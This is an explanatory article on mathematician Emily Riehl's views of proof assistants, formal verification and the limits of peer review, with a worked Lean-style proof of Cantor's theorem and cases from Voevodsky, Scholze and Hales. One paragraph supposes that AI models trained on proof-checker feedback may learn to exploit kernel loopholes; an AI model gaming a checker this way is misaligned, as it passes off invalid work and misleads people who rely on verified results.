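# Emily Riehl on formal verification, refereeing and trust in mathematical proof

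## Who is Emily Riehl, and what does a proof assistant check?

Emily Riehl is an American mathematician who studies higher category theory and is the Kelly Miller Professor of Mathematics at Johns Hopkins University. She also writes and speaks about proof assistants, which are programs that check, step by step, a proof written in a precise formal language. In talks and interviews, mostly from 2025 and 2026, she asks what makes a mathematical proof trustworthy now that language models can produce pages of text that look like a proof.

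Category theory studies mathematical objects through the arrows (functions, for instance) between them. Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane started it with a 1945 paper in which, according to Quanta Magazine's *Emily Riehl Conducts the Mathematical Orchestra From the Middle* (2020), they urged mathematicians to give up equality for the richer idea of equivalence. In an ordinary category, the arrows from one object to another form a set, and two arrows are either equal or not. Riehl works mostly with ∞-categories, where the arrows form a space in which one or more paths may connect two arrows, and further paths may connect those paths. Her lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, *Synthetic Perspectives on Higher Structures*, uses "higher structures" to mean structures that have spaces where the older ones have sets. Working with these paths takes more bookkeeping.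 Where an ordinary category theorist writes an equation, a higher category theorist has to say which path connects the two sides, and then show that all the chosen paths fit together. *Elements of ∞-Category Theory* (2022), which Riehl wrote with Dominic Verity, is 763 pages long. Her earlier textbook, *Category Theory in Context* (2016), covers the ordinary theory for advanced students.

As a journal editor, Riehl has to find referees for work of this kind. *Emily Riehl*, a profile from the Pacific Institute for the Mathematical Sciences (PIMS), lists her on the editorial boards of *Homology, Homotopy, and Applications* and *Mathematical Logic Quarterly*, and as an incoming member of the board of the *Bulletin of the AMS*. In her talk *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, she says papers in her subfield are often "long, technical, and difficult to referee", and that as an editor she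 is extremely concerned about AI-generated proofs, though she also has doubts about peer review of papers written by humans.

### From indifference to Lean

Riehl came to proof assistants from outside logic, and she speaks about them as a working mathematician who uses them rather than builds them. In *Thoughts on the future of type theory in mathematics*, Riehl (2026) admits that when she earned her PhD in 2011, she could not state the axioms of set theory and had little interest in foundations, which she thinks is typical of mathematicians. She happened to know some people who worked on homotopy type theory, a formal system whose basic objects behave like spaces, and she heard about it in seminars. She then began a few projects of her own, partly "to have something to say at the conferences" that invited her. Certain details in the proofs stayed unclear to her until she taught a graduate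 course on the subject and wrote its problem sets in Agda, a proof assistant. She still does not call herself an expert, although she often finds herself evangelizing.

Her teaching also changed. In spring 2019 she started a fairly standard introduction-to-proofs course at Johns Hopkins, covering truth tables, sets and induction, with a single week on constructive mathematics and the proof assistant Rocq. By February 2023, in a PIMS lecture at the University of Regina, she was exploring a course that would teach students to write proofs informally in dependent type theory, the formal system behind many proof assistants, arguing that it is closer to how mathematicians already think. She taught an experimental version in fall 2025, using the proof assistant Lean, and turned it into an online game. In spring 2026 she was revising *Category Theory in Context*. Riehl says that she had learned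 a few new theorems since the first edition, but that type theory prompted the more significant changes.

Riehl reuses her slides and mostly leaves them undated, but putting the talks in order shows how her argument grew. *Prospects for Computer Formalization of Infinite-Dimensional Category Theory*, a 2024 colloquium at UCLouvain in Belgium, is about her own subject. The first version of *Can machines think logically?*, for a Johns Hopkins symposium on the science of AI held sometime between spring 2024 and early 2025, covers chatbots and proof assistants but not refereeing. The refereeing argument appears on 30 May 2025, in the first version of *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, and again on 5 June, in a longer version of *Can machines think logically?* at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. In August, Scientific American published her opinion essay *AI Took on the Math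 Olympiad*. She gave her fullest account of how a proof assistant works on 15 September 2025 at the Lorentz Center in Leiden, on the opening day of a workshop described in Breman (2025), *Workshop “Mechanization and mathematical research”*. In 2026 she took part in a radio conversation with the mathematician Daniel Litt on 27 March, Science Friday's *Move over, vibe-coding. Vibe-proving is here for math* (2026), and gave the talk on type theory in May at the TYPES conference in Gothenburg.

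### Kernel, elaborator, library

Trust in a proof assistant depends most on its kernel, a core program that contains the rules of one logical system and checks whether each step of a proof obeys them. The kernel's own language requires every detail to be explicit, so users write in a more comfortable formal language, which Riehl calls the vernacular, and a layer called the elaborator interprets it. If a user writes A + B for two matrices, the elaborator has to work out that the plus sign means addition of matrices, not numbers, and fill that in before the proof reaches the kernel.

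A formal proof must also either contain every definition and theorem it depends on or refer to a library where other people have already formalized them. The main library for Lean is Mathlib. A user may assume a theorem and leave the proof for later, which in Lean means typing "sorry" where the proof should go, but must still state the theorem formally.

Riehl's slides illustrate this with a proof from linear algebra that the symmetric matrices (those with A<sub>ij</sub> = A<sub>ji</sub> for all i and j) form a subspace. The user states the claim, and Lean generates a list of things to prove. One of them is that the sum of two symmetric matrices A and B is symmetric. The user unfolds this to (A + B)<sub>ij</sub> = (A + B)<sub>ji</sub>, and then, by the definition of matrix addition, to A<sub>ij</sub> + B<sub>ij</sub> = A<sub>ji</sub> + B<sub>ji</sub>. This follows from the assumption that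 A and B are symmetric, so Lean reports no remaining goals and the user goes on to the next item. Throughout, a side panel displays the current assumptions and what is left to prove. Riehl compares the experience to writing code with useful real-time feedback.

### Statements as types

The kernel checks each step of a proof using dependent type theory, in which everything has a type. The notation n : ℕ, for example, means that n is an element of the type of natural numbers. Proof checking is possible because a statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an element of that type. Each logical word in a statement determines what form its proof must take.

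| Statement | What a proof of it consists of |
| --- | --- |
| P → Q (P implies Q) | a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q |
| P ∧ Q (P and Q) | a pair: a proof of P and a proof of Q |
| ∀ x : A, P(x) (for all x) | a function that gives a proof of P(x) for each x in A |
| ∃ x : A, P(x) (there exists x) | a particular x, with a proof of P(x) |
| ⊥ (falsehood) | nothing; this type has no elements |
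| ¬P (not P) | a function from proofs of P to ⊥ |

Every form of type has introduction rules for constructing an element and elimination rules for using an existing one. A proof of any length consists of nested applications of these rules, and the kernel checks that each part has the type its position requires. Programmers call this type-checking. A compiler does much the same when it rejects code that adds a number to a list.

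### Cantor's theorem, line by line

Riehl takes as her example Georg Cantor's theorem that no function from the natural numbers to the sets of natural numbers is surjective, meaning that any such function misses at least one set. Write 𝔓(ℕ) for the type of all sets of natural numbers. The theorem becomes this type:

> (∀ f : ℕ → 𝔓(ℕ)), (∀ S : 𝔓(ℕ), ∃ n : ℕ, f(n) = S) → ⊥

In words: take any function f, suppose that every set S is f(n) for some n, and a contradiction follows.

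The user begins, "Assume f is a surjection from ℕ to 𝔓(ℕ)." This step is allowed because the type is that of a function with two inputs. The program records f : ℕ → 𝔓(ℕ) and a hypothesis h that every set S equals f(n) for some n. The goal becomes ⊥. Since ⊥ has no elements of its own, the user can prove it only by deriving a contradiction from the hypotheses.

Next, the user enters Cantor's idea by defining D = {k : ℕ | k ∉ f(k)}, the set of numbers that do not belong to the set f assigns to them. For example, if f(0) is the set of even numbers, then 0 is left out of D because it belongs to f(0), and if f(1) is {5}, then 1 is included. At this step the program checks only that D is an element of 𝔓(ℕ), not whether it is a clever set to define. D passes because k is a number and f(k) is a set of numbers, so "k ∉ f(k)" makes sense for every k. If the user had typed "f(k) ∉ k" by mistake, the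 check would have failed immediately.

The user now applies the hypothesis h to D. Because h takes any set of natural numbers as input and D is such a set, h(D) is a proof that some n satisfies f(n) = D. The elimination rule for "there exists" then allows the user to name such a number d and obtain a proof s that f(d) = D.

Is d in D? The user invokes a tautology, t : (∀ P : Prop), (P ↔ ¬P) → ⊥, which says that no proposition is equivalent to its own negation, and applies it to the proposition d ∈ D. The program confirms that d ∈ D is a proposition and that t would deliver ⊥, which is the goal. What remains is the equivalence that t needs as input:

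> ((d ∈ D) → (d ∉ D)) ∧ ((d ∉ D) → (d ∈ D))

This is an "and", so the program requires a pair of proofs, and a user who supplied only one would get an error. For the left half, assume d ∈ D. By s, f(d) = D, so d ∈ f(d). But D contains only numbers k that are *not* in f(k), so d ∉ D. For the right half, assume d ∉ D. Then, again by s, d ∉ f(d). This is the condition for membership in D, so d ∈ D. In both halves the program checks that s justifies replacing D with f(d) and that the last step matches the definition of D. The user's completed term now has the type of the theorem, and the kernel accepts it.

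A textbook would give this proof in three or four lines, and the formal version follows the same argument. Unlike a textbook reader, who may accept "so d ∉ D" without working it out, the kernel has to check that step.

### What acceptance guarantees

When the kernel accepts a proof with no "sorry" in it or in anything it relies on, the formal statement follows from the rules and axioms of the system. The proof has no missing cases, and none of its steps rest on the author's reputation. Riehl says on Science Friday that if an author waves their hands over a few steps, the program will not accept the proof and will mark exactly which parts still lack a justification.

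In her Scientific American essay, Riehl imagines receiving a letter with a purported proof from a stranger in Erode, the Indian city where the self-taught mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan was born. Checking a proof written in ordinary prose would take her hours of line-by-line study. If the stranger had written it in a suitable formal language, a proof assistant could check the logic, and she would only need to understand the technical terms in the statement of the theorem.

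Riehl warns in her Leiden slides that a proof assistant cannot check whether the formal definitions and theorem statements capture what the user had in mind, and she told the Applied Physics Laboratory audience that verifying this is the user's job. In the Cantor example, suppose the user types ∀ n where the statement should have ∃ n. The hypothesis then becomes that every set S equals f(n) for *every* n, so f(0) would have to be both the empty set and the set of all numbers, which is impossible. A two-line proof derives ⊥ from this hypothesis, and the kernel accepts it, even though the file headed "cantor" now proves only a triviality.

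A slip of that kind is easy to catch in a one-line statement but much harder to catch in a definition, because a theorem can look correct when one of its terms was defined slightly wrong two hundred lines earlier or in another file. In the worst case, the definition is so strict that nothing satisfies it, and every theorem of the form "for all such objects..." is true and provable but empty. In a field like Riehl's, where the definitions took a lot of work to get right, reading them takes an expert. Formal checking can enormously reduce how much the expert has to read, but an expert still has to read the definitions.

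Acceptance can also mislead because the checker is software, and software has bugs. The division into kernel and elaborator limits the damage. A faulty elaborator may translate the user's text into something unintended, but the kernel still checks the result. The outcome is then a valid proof of the wrong statement, and someone who inspects the translated statement can find the error. Only a fault in the kernel (or an inconsistency in the logical system it implements) could let through a proof of something false. Designers therefore try to keep kernels small, and it helps to run the same proof through a second, independently written checker. Riehl calls the kernel "trusted", and in her Gothenburg talk she quotes the mathematician Michael Shulman on the "near-absolute trustworthiness" of proof assistants.

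For a human author, the risk from kernel bugs is probably very small, since a person with a mistaken proof would have to hit by accident on a bug that lets that very mistake through. The risk is less obviously small for AI systems. Riehl mentions on Science Friday that some start-ups train their models on feedback from the proof assistant, and training that rewards acceptance will reward exploiting a loophole in the checker as readily as finding a proof. Even so, a misstated theorem looks like the larger worry in both cases, because everyone who uses Lean tests the same kernel every day, while each new theorem brings a new statement that perhaps nobody but its author has read.

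## Why does Riehl think refereeing is not enough?

Since about 2010, researchers in psychology, medicine and other fields have repeated many published experiments and often failed to get the published result, a problem they call the replication crisis. In her talk *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, Riehl asks why mathematics has largely avoided such a crisis. She doesn't believe the reason is that referees, the experts a journal picks to check a submitted paper, catch the errors before publication. She calls that explanation peer review in theory, and points out that the mathematical literature contains famous mistakes and even theorems that contradict each other.

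In Riehl's account, peer review in practice relies more on readers than on referees. A mathematical paper contains its own evidence, so in principle any reader can reproduce the proof and see why the result is true. If a paper has enough readers, someone eventually catches the mistakes, and Riehl added in her 2026 Gothenburg talk that this person is often one of the authors. She also thinks it matters that human mathematicians are careful about claiming to have a proof, a safeguard that AI-written papers may lack.

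She gave a further reason in November 2025, in Buzzard's *Discussion* (2025), a thread on the Lean users' forum that grew out of a slide of hers posted by the number theorist Kevin Buzzard. She wrote that there is more evidence for a human proof than appears in the paper, drawing on a 1994 essay in which William Thurston describes how much of a proof gets lost between the mathematician's head, speech and writing. Someone can often supply a step that the written version skips, and the theorem is often true even if the written proof contains a mistake. A literature could therefore contain a lot of flawed proofs but rather few false theorems, which is roughly what one would expect if mathematicians test a result against examples and neighbouring theorems as well as proving it.

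### What referees check

The best evidence on what referees do comes from *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, for which the sociologist Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 95 people, 87 of them journal editors, and collected 100 technical referee reports. When asked how they check a paper, many began by saying that they do not read it line by line. They look for the main structure of the argument, find the steps that must be hard, and skip what looks routine. One, who had thought about the problem before and knew where the hard part had to be, described opening a 70-page paper at page 37. Another read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and "simply believed the second part because it was very plausible". Checking a paper took eight to ten hours on average, although some recalled spending 50 hours, or six weeks. Most journals ask for only one technical report because the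 work is so heavy.

This is a sensible way to use scarce time, and a referee may notice that a result looks too strong for the methods or that the level of detail suddenly drops. But the method is weakest when an argument looks like others the referee has seen. Trust in the author matters too. Editors told Greiffenhagen that referees read established authors less closely, and one thought the process would break down if every paper got as much scrutiny as a new PhD's.

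Referees seldom find an outright mistake. More often they find gaps, steps they can't follow, which the author can usually fill in. When Nick Katz refereed Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he asked about a step that turned out to contain a fundamental flaw, which Wiles could not fix at first. Katz had missed it when he sat through Wiles's lectures on the proof. Occasionally nobody can determine whether a proof is correct. One editor, puzzled that no expert would give an opinion on a paper, learned at a party that the specialists doubted the result but had not found a mistake.

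Errors mostly come to light later, when someone tries to use the result, and Greiffenhagen's interviewees agreed with Riehl that authors often find the errors themselves. One interviewee had withdrawn his paper from a leading journal, *Inventiones*, after he spotted a serious mistake in the page proofs that the referee had missed. The theorem was correct, and someone else proved it two years later. But many papers have hardly any users, and an error in one of them can go unnoticed indefinitely.

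Interviews can't show how common such errors are, and these lean towards high-ranking journals, where several editors thought the refereeing was better. *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) reports an automated search for errors in more than 65,000 papers from the preprint server arXiv. The error rate was 6.1% among 3,720 papers in category theory, Riehl's field, and 11.4% in dynamical systems. These figures make it hard to believe that the literature is free of errors, but they don't measure how well refereeing works, since a preprint may never have had a referee and a paper with an error may still have a true theorem.

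### Voevodsky's two errors

Riehl's first example of the safeguards failing comes from Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. In the summer 2014 newsletter of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, he described errors in two of his papers.

Voevodsky wrote "Cohomological Theory of Presheaves with Transfers" in 1992–93. The paper helped lay the foundations of motivic cohomology, which attaches algebraic invariants to shapes defined by polynomial equations. He wrote it partly to get around a faulty lemma in an earlier paper by Spencer Bloch, whose eventual repair replaced one paragraph with thirty pages. From 1993 several groups of mathematicians studied Voevodsky's paper in seminars and used it in their own work, but none of them noticed anything wrong. In 1999–2000 he lectured at the Institute, with Pierre Deligne taking notes and checking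 every step, and discovered a mistake in the proof of a key lemma. The lemma as stated could not be repaired. He proved a weaker and more complicated one, which was enough for all the applications, and published the corrected argument in 2006.

Expert readers missed the mistake for about seven years, and Voevodsky did not think this was an accident. He wrote that a technical argument that comes from a trusted author, is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct is "hardly ever checked in detail". Riehl often quotes this line in her talks, and Greiffenhagen's interviewees say similar things about their own refereeing.

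The other error lasted much longer. In 1989 Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a paper claiming to prove an idea of Alexander Grothendieck's that connects spaces with ∞-groupoids, which are ∞-categories whose arrows can all be reversed. In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a preprint that implied their main result was false. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky went on believing the theorem until the autumn of 2013, 15 years after Simpson's preprint. Simpson had a counterexample but could not point to the step where the proof went wrong, so it was unclear which side had made the mistake. Both authors had strong reputations, and other mathematicians stopped using the result without challenging them on it.

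I think these two cases bear differently on Riehl's argument.

The motivic error supports her optimism, since the author found it and the applications survived. The ∞-groupoids paper does not support it, because its main theorem was false and one of the two people who knew the proof best defended it for fifteen years. The paper's subject is also very close to Riehl's own.

Riehl says that Voevodsky turned to formalization to resolve doubts about his own proofs. By his own account, he worried at least as much about proofs he had not yet written. He was working on what he called 2-theories, whose "formulas" are three-dimensional diagrams, and he asked who would catch his mistakes there if mistakes in much simpler arguments took years to uncover. Around 2000 he looked for a practical proof assistant but found none that suited his mathematics. He then developed new foundations, known as univalent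 foundations, using the type theory behind Rocq. Much of the homotopy type theory that Riehl later heard about in seminars came from this work. By 2014 he was doing his mathematics with a proof assistant and no longer went home worrying about errors. In *Univalent Foundations*, the lecture behind the newsletter article, Voevodsky (2014) predicted that proof assistants would sooner or later become the norm.

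### Scholze and Hales

Voevodsky's motivic paper had plenty of readers. Peter Scholze, another Fields medalist, suspected that one of his proofs had none. With Dustin Clausen he had developed condensed mathematics, which replaces topological spaces with objects called condensed sets that behave better in algebra. Whether this works for analysis over the real numbers depends on a theorem whose core is the statement

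> Ext<sup>i</sup>(M, V) = 0 for all i ≥ 1.

Here M is a certain space of measures and V is a complete real vector space with a suitable notion of length. For i = 1, the equation means that the only way to combine V and M into a larger object is to put them side by side.

In *Liquid tensor experiment*, a December 2020 blog post, Scholze challenged people to formalize the proof. He had spent much of 2019 obsessed with it, and he thought nobody else had dared to look at the details. Study groups around the world were reading about condensed mathematics, but as far as he knew, they had all stopped short of this proof. He expected mathematicians to use the theorem without checking its proof, so a mistake could go unnoticed, and he did not consider 99.9% certainty enough for a result this important. He also worried that he could convince others of a wrong proof. He had twice received full marks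 for a wrong solution in selection exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and some top mathematicians had once accepted a proof of his that had a fatal mistake.

Johan Commelin, who led the work in Lean, worried instead that the rest of the world might just shrug after two years of effort, because Peter Scholze had already proved the theorem. He told Quanta Magazine (2021) that he had therefore asked Scholze to vouch publicly for the project's importance. This illustrates Voevodsky's point about trusted authors, because Commelin expected mathematicians to be surer of the theorem than Scholze was. The team finished confirming the theorem on 14 July 2022, a year and a half after the challenge, as Commelin (2022) announced in *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment*.

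Riehl tells the story of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture under the title "A proof too long to referee?" In 1998 Hales announced a proof of Johannes Kepler's 1611 conjecture that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the familiar pyramid stacking. He had split the problem into a great many cases, which a computer handled by solving linear programming problems (maximizing or minimizing a quantity under linear constraints). After four years, a panel of 12 referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* published it in 2005. The unabridged version came to 339 pages, with around 3 gigabytes of computer files.

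Hales started a project to verify the proof himself, and eleven years later he and his collaborators had a complete formal version in the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle, described in a paper with 22 authors. His referees had done far more than referees normally do and were honest about where they had stopped, so the problem was the assumption that any reader can reproduce a proof.

In both cases, formalization confirmed the theorem. These cases are good evidence that ordinary checking can leave even the author, or a dozen experts, less than certain, but much weaker evidence that it lets false theorems through. Of Riehl's examples, only the ∞-groupoids paper shows a false theorem getting through, and the warning in that case was another mathematician's counterexample.

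### Riehl's own paper

Riehl also gives one of her own papers as an example, an 87-page preprint written with four co-authors and accompanied by a library of proofs checked in Agda. They submitted it in September 2024. At the Leiden workshop a year later, Riehl said they were still waiting for a referee report.

*The equivariant model structure on cartesian cubical sets* (Awodey, Cavallo and colleagues, 2026) has since appeared in *Advances in Mathematics*. According to its printed dates, the journal received the paper on 18 September 2024, received a revised version on 2 April 2026 and accepted it two days later, about eighteen and a half months after submission. The wait was long but perhaps not extraordinary, since Greiffenhagen cites a finding that mathematics papers typically take more than a year to get from preprint server to journal.

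Even with the Agda library, the referees had plenty to do. Awodey and colleagues construct a model of homotopy type theory, which interprets the theory's rules in terms of cube-shaped building blocks, and the appendix on the formalization deals with this construction. They also give a conventional proof, on paper, that the model gives the usual homotopy theory of spaces, unlike earlier models of this kind. A referee would have had to read that proof and judge whether the results were worth publishing. We can't tell from the dates how long anyone spent reading, or whether the library saved them any time.

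### Where does agreement come from?

The philosopher Clarke-Doane, in *Proof and Agreement in Mathematics*, a written reply to Riehl, grants that careful refereeing and care in claiming proofs are part of the reason mathematicians disagree so little. He doubts that they are the main part. (Riehl herself puts little weight on refereeing, so on that point they are closer than the reply suggests.)

Clarke-Doane asks what mathematicians agree on when they accept Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. If they agree that infinitely many primes exist, they are making a bold claim about how many objects there are. They may agree only that the theorem follows from the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. But then they must already agree on which logic is correct, and most mathematicians have never taken a position on that. The safest option is that they agree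 the theorem follows from the axioms *in classical logic*, which people who prefer another logic could also accept. Clarke-Doane argues that even this isn't neutral, because what follows in a given logic can depend on the logic one uses to check. An ultrafinitist, who doubts that extremely large numbers exist, might deny that a very long string of symbols is a proof in classical logic when a classical mathematician would say it is. Clarke-Doane accepts that such disputes are rare and asks why, since proof can't be the explanation if accepting a proof already requires a shared logic.

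Clarke-Doane's question is a good one, but Riehl is asking how often published arguments fail by standards that their authors and readers already share. Voevodsky's faulty lemma, for example, was a mistake by his own standards. A proof assistant doesn't settle Clarke-Doane's question, since people still have to agree on the rules its kernel applies. In practice, mathematicians can often keep track of differences in the rules they accept without quarrelling. Awodey and colleagues build their model using only constructive reasoning, which doesn't use the law of excluded middle (the rule that every statement is either true or false), and they say that their comparison with ordinary spaces needs classical logic.

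## Should mathematicians formalize their proofs as a matter of routine?

Riehl stops short of recommending that mathematicians formalize everything before publishing it, even though a room of experts can miss a mistake for seven years. In her September 2025 talk in Leiden, she called formalization "new and not yet widely practiced" and said that proof assistants are still very difficult for a working mathematician to use efficiently. She finds it plausible that everyday practice will change dramatically in the coming decades, given progress in formal systems designed for a particular subject and in autoformalization, in which an AI system writes the formal proof. Since the talk, autoformalization has advanced much faster than that timescale would suggest.

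### What the formalizer gains

Much of Riehl's case for formalizing is about how it affects the mathematician. She calls the pedantry "both deeply frustrating and unexpectedly seductive". A mathematician can write a paragraph of ordinary mathematics while thinking a little unclearly, but the proof assistant will reject the same thought in formal language, so there is no point in typing until it is clear. She finds this helps her concentrate. She also says it "feels great" when the program regularly confirms that her work so far is correct, whereas on a typical research day she makes no progress that she could measure.

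Some mathematicians also say that formalizing has taught them to state theorems more precisely on paper. Riehl sees the same improvement in her revised textbook but credits dependent type theory as much as formalizing. Someone could presumably get the benefit of dependent type theory without formalizing anything.

Formalization has also caught an error in Riehl's own work. In *Formalizing the ∞-Categorical Yoneda Lemma*, Kudasov, Riehl and Weinberger (2023) report that a published proof by Riehl and Michael Shulman was circular, because one of the lemmas it cited assumed the conclusion. The theorem was true, and the formalization supplied a new proof. They admit that Riehl and Shulman could have caught the mistake themselves, but writing the argument out formally made the mistake impossible to overlook.

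### From one page to 2,240 lines

Riehl has measured how much work formalization takes, using a result from her book with Verity whose proof there takes less than a page. The result says that ordinary categories are included among the ∞-categories, and that every ∞-category collapses to an ordinary one in a best possible way. Formalizing it in Lean took her and Mario Carneiro three months of part-time work. They submitted the 2,240 lines of code to Mathlib in seven parts, and the review took about six more months. They then wrote a 19-page paper about the work. Riehl calls this a 19-fold expansion, comparing the length of the paper with that of the original proof. At 50 lines a page, the code would fill about 45 pages.

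Part of the trouble was that Mathlib, Lean's library, had no proof that categories can be glued together along any (suitably small) diagram. With one, Carneiro and Riehl (2025) explain in *Formalizing colimits in Cat*, they could have got their main construction from a general theorem already in the library. As an example of gluing, take a category with a single arrow from 0 to 1 and join the two ends. The arrow becomes a loop, and since arrows that meet can always be composed, there must also be arrows for going round twice, three times and so on, one for each natural number. As far as Carneiro and Riehl know, nobody had formalized the general gluing theorem in any proof assistant. Its neatest textbook proof uses the result they were trying to prove, so they had to construct that result directly and got the gluing theorem as a corollary.

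The months of review did improve the code. The reviewer, Joël Riou, suggested a more abstract way to organize one of the worst arguments and formalized a lemma that shortened another. The 19 shouldn't be taken as typical of mathematics, since Carneiro and Riehl cite an old assessment of category theory as "notoriously hard to formalize in any kind of system", and both knew Lean well before they started.

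### Invisible mathematics

In *Formalizing invisible mathematics*, Riehl uses "invisible mathematics" to mean any mathematics that a reader can't see in a pen-and-paper proof but can see in the formalized version. She credits the logician Andrej Bauer with using the title first. In his abstract, posted on the blog Mathematics and Computation under *Formalizing invisible mathematics* (2023), Bauer points to the unspoken conventions that mathematicians rely on alongside the written text.

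A good example is equality between functors, which are maps that send the objects and arrows of one category to those of another. On paper, functors F and G are equal when F(X) = G(X) for every object X and F(f) = G(f) for every arrow f. Lean rejects the second equation as meaningless. If f goes from X to Y, then F(f) is an arrow from F(X) to F(Y), while G(f) is an arrow from G(X) to G(Y). To Lean these belong to different types, even if the user has already proved that F(X) = G(X) and F(Y) = G(Y). The user has to turn those two equalities into arrows e<sub>X</sub> : F(X) → G(X) and e<sub>Y</sub> : F(Y) → G(Y), and prove instead that

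> F(f) = e<sub>Y</sub><sup>−1</sup> ∘ G(f) ∘ e<sub>X</sub>.

The extra arrows then appear in later goals and need their own lemmas. A comment in Mathlib advises against proving such equalities ("usually you don't really want to do this"), but Carneiro and Riehl had to prove them because their theorem is about equality of functors.

Other invisible mathematics comes from what experts know. Carneiro and Riehl had to show that a map between two structures respected 31 operations. Specialists know a general theory that reduces the check to a few basic operations, but Mathlib did not contain it, so Carneiro and Riehl worked through nine groups of cases by hand. Riou's lemma later reduced the task to eight basic operations. A category of all categories also raises problems of size, with the risk of paradoxes like those of a set of all sets. Authors usually deal with these in a footnote, but Lean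 requires an explicit size level for every collection, and Riehl says she is embarrassed by her poor understanding of how various constructions affect these levels.

Formalizers in other fields have had similar experiences. In *Formalizing the proof of an intermediate-level algebra theorem*, Chambert-Loir (2023) formalized a standard fact of group theory, that the alternating groups on five or more elements are simple. He found that many textbook proofs depend on case distinctions and mental steps that are awkward to specify exactly, and he wasn't sure the usual explanations were good enough for students either. He chose a less common proof, which led him to a part of nineteenth-century group theory that undergraduates are now rarely taught. In his case the demand for detail was mathematically useful, and Riehl likewise says that formalization exposes muddled thinking.

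Even a reviewed library can contain a mistake that no kernel detects. Riehl mentions that Riou found an error in Mathlib's definition of Kan complexes, the usual model for ∞-groupoids. Lean users had proved very few theorems about Kan complexes at the time, which may be why the error had gone unnoticed.

### A foundation built for the subject

Riehl's own remedy is a different formal system. Much of the invisible work in her field comes from describing ∞-categories in a language designed for sets, so she would use one in which arrows and paths are basic. *Could ∞-category theory be taught to undergraduates?* (Riehl, 2023) surveys two programmes for bringing the subject closer to ordinary category theory. Riehl and Shulman had already designed a suitable system, simplicial type theory, and Nikolai Kudasov wrote the proof assistant Rzk to support it. Their test case was the Yoneda lemma, which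 many regard as the fundamental theorem of category theory. Roughly, it means that an object is determined by its relationships to all the other objects.

The idea is easiest to see with numbers, where an arrow goes from x to y whenever x ≤ y. By the lemma, a ≤ b exactly when every x ≤ a also satisfies x ≤ b. If a ≤ b and x ≤ a, then x ≤ b. Conversely, taking x = a gives a ≤ b.

In a general category there may be many arrows from a to b, and the lemma matches each of them with a rule φ that turns arrows into a (from anywhere) into arrows into b. Given an arrow u from a to b, the rule is "do f, then u", or φ(f) = u ∘ f. Given a rule φ, one recovers the arrow by applying φ to the identity arrow id<sub>a</sub>, which is the trick of putting x = a again. These two procedures undo each other because

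> u ∘ id<sub>a</sub> = u  and  φ(id<sub>a</sub>) ∘ f = φ(id<sub>a</sub> ∘ f) = φ(f).

The second calculation works only if φ is *natural*, meaning compatible with composition. In an ordinary category, that is an equation to check. In an ∞-category, anyone working with sets has to manage an infinite amount of data about paths. In Rzk, every rule φ of the right type is automatically natural, and the proof is close to the two equations above. Definitions are also shorter. For instance, a pre-∞-category is a type in which every composable pair of arrows has a unique composite, where "unique" means that the space of choices can be shrunk to a point.

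Rzk only moves some of the difficulty elsewhere. Kudasov and colleagues still had to do considerable work to show that arrows behave well under composition, and it takes a separate argument, outside Rzk, to show that its theorems hold for ∞-categories as other mathematicians define them. The system was also too weak to prove everything in the existing theory. Lean's kernel treats every type as a set, so nobody can simply copy the Rzk library into Mathlib. In 2026 Riehl listed communication between such libraries among her open questions. An experimental kernel also has far fewer users than Lean's to find its bugs. Riehl has hedged by also working in Lean, on the ∞-cosmos project, which starts from axioms that describe how ∞-categories behave.

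### Certainty and understanding

Better foundations would make formal proofs easier to write, but Riehl would still have a reservation, because she considers human understanding "the real point of what we do". She draws on Thurston's 1994 essay, which discusses the four-colour theorem. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof relied on a massive computer calculation and caused a controversy. Thurston thought people wanted to understand *why* the theorem was true, and that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem. He compared them to beginners who print out the first 10,000 primes and then discover that they have no use for the list.

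Georges Gonthier later formalized the four-colour theorem in the proof assistant now called Rocq. If Thurston was right about the controversy, the formalization could not have settled it, because a formal proof makes people more certain of something they already believed.

Riehl also quotes Terence Tao, who divides mathematical education into three stages. Students begin with intuition and examples (pre-rigorous), then learn to write proper proofs (rigorous), and eventually return to intuition, now backed by rigour (post-rigorous). Tao writes that "the point of rigour is not to destroy all intuition" but to destroy the bad kind. Riehl observes in *Formalizing post-rigorous mathematics* that mathematicians often fall short of this ideal. In practice, a "post-rigorous" proof may omit details and make claims that are not quite true as stated, while remaining "morally correct".

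In Riehl's own field, a two-volume study in derived algebraic geometry, nearly 1,000 pages long, lists seven statements that it uses without proof. A well-known survey calls the cobordism hypothesis a theorem, although only a detailed sketch of the proof had appeared at the time. Formalization would still allow work like this. An author could openly assume the seven statements, as long as each was stated in exactly the form the argument needs, and formalizing a sketch would show where the gaps are. In a literature where experts disagree about whether something counts as proved, making assumptions and gaps explicit seems to me a stronger reason to use proof assistants than finding isolated errors.

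### Baez against, Shulman for

John Baez, a retired mathematician well known for his work on higher categories, wants none of it. He joined a forum thread about one of Riehl's talks, Blanchard's *Emily Riehl, proof validation of AI-generated math* (2025), to say that he did not plan to spend time formalizing anything. He went into mathematics to understand things and explain them, and he finds computer syntax "both dull and annoying", since it makes him think about matching parentheses. He also doesn't much care whether some published results contain mistakes. People catch the important ones eventually, he argued, and he is far more likely to die falling down the stairs than to cause anything serious with a faulty proof. (Another participant, David Michael Roberts, replied that such a mistake might have delayed a postdoc's research by a couple of years.)

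Baez also objected that routine formalization could create bad incentives. He cited Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. If universities and journals come to prize formal proofs, he argued, people will produce large numbers of correct proofs of boring results. Matteo Capucci answered that this did not sound very different from the present. Baez replied that AI would amplify the problem immensely, because output would no longer be limited by how fast professors can type.

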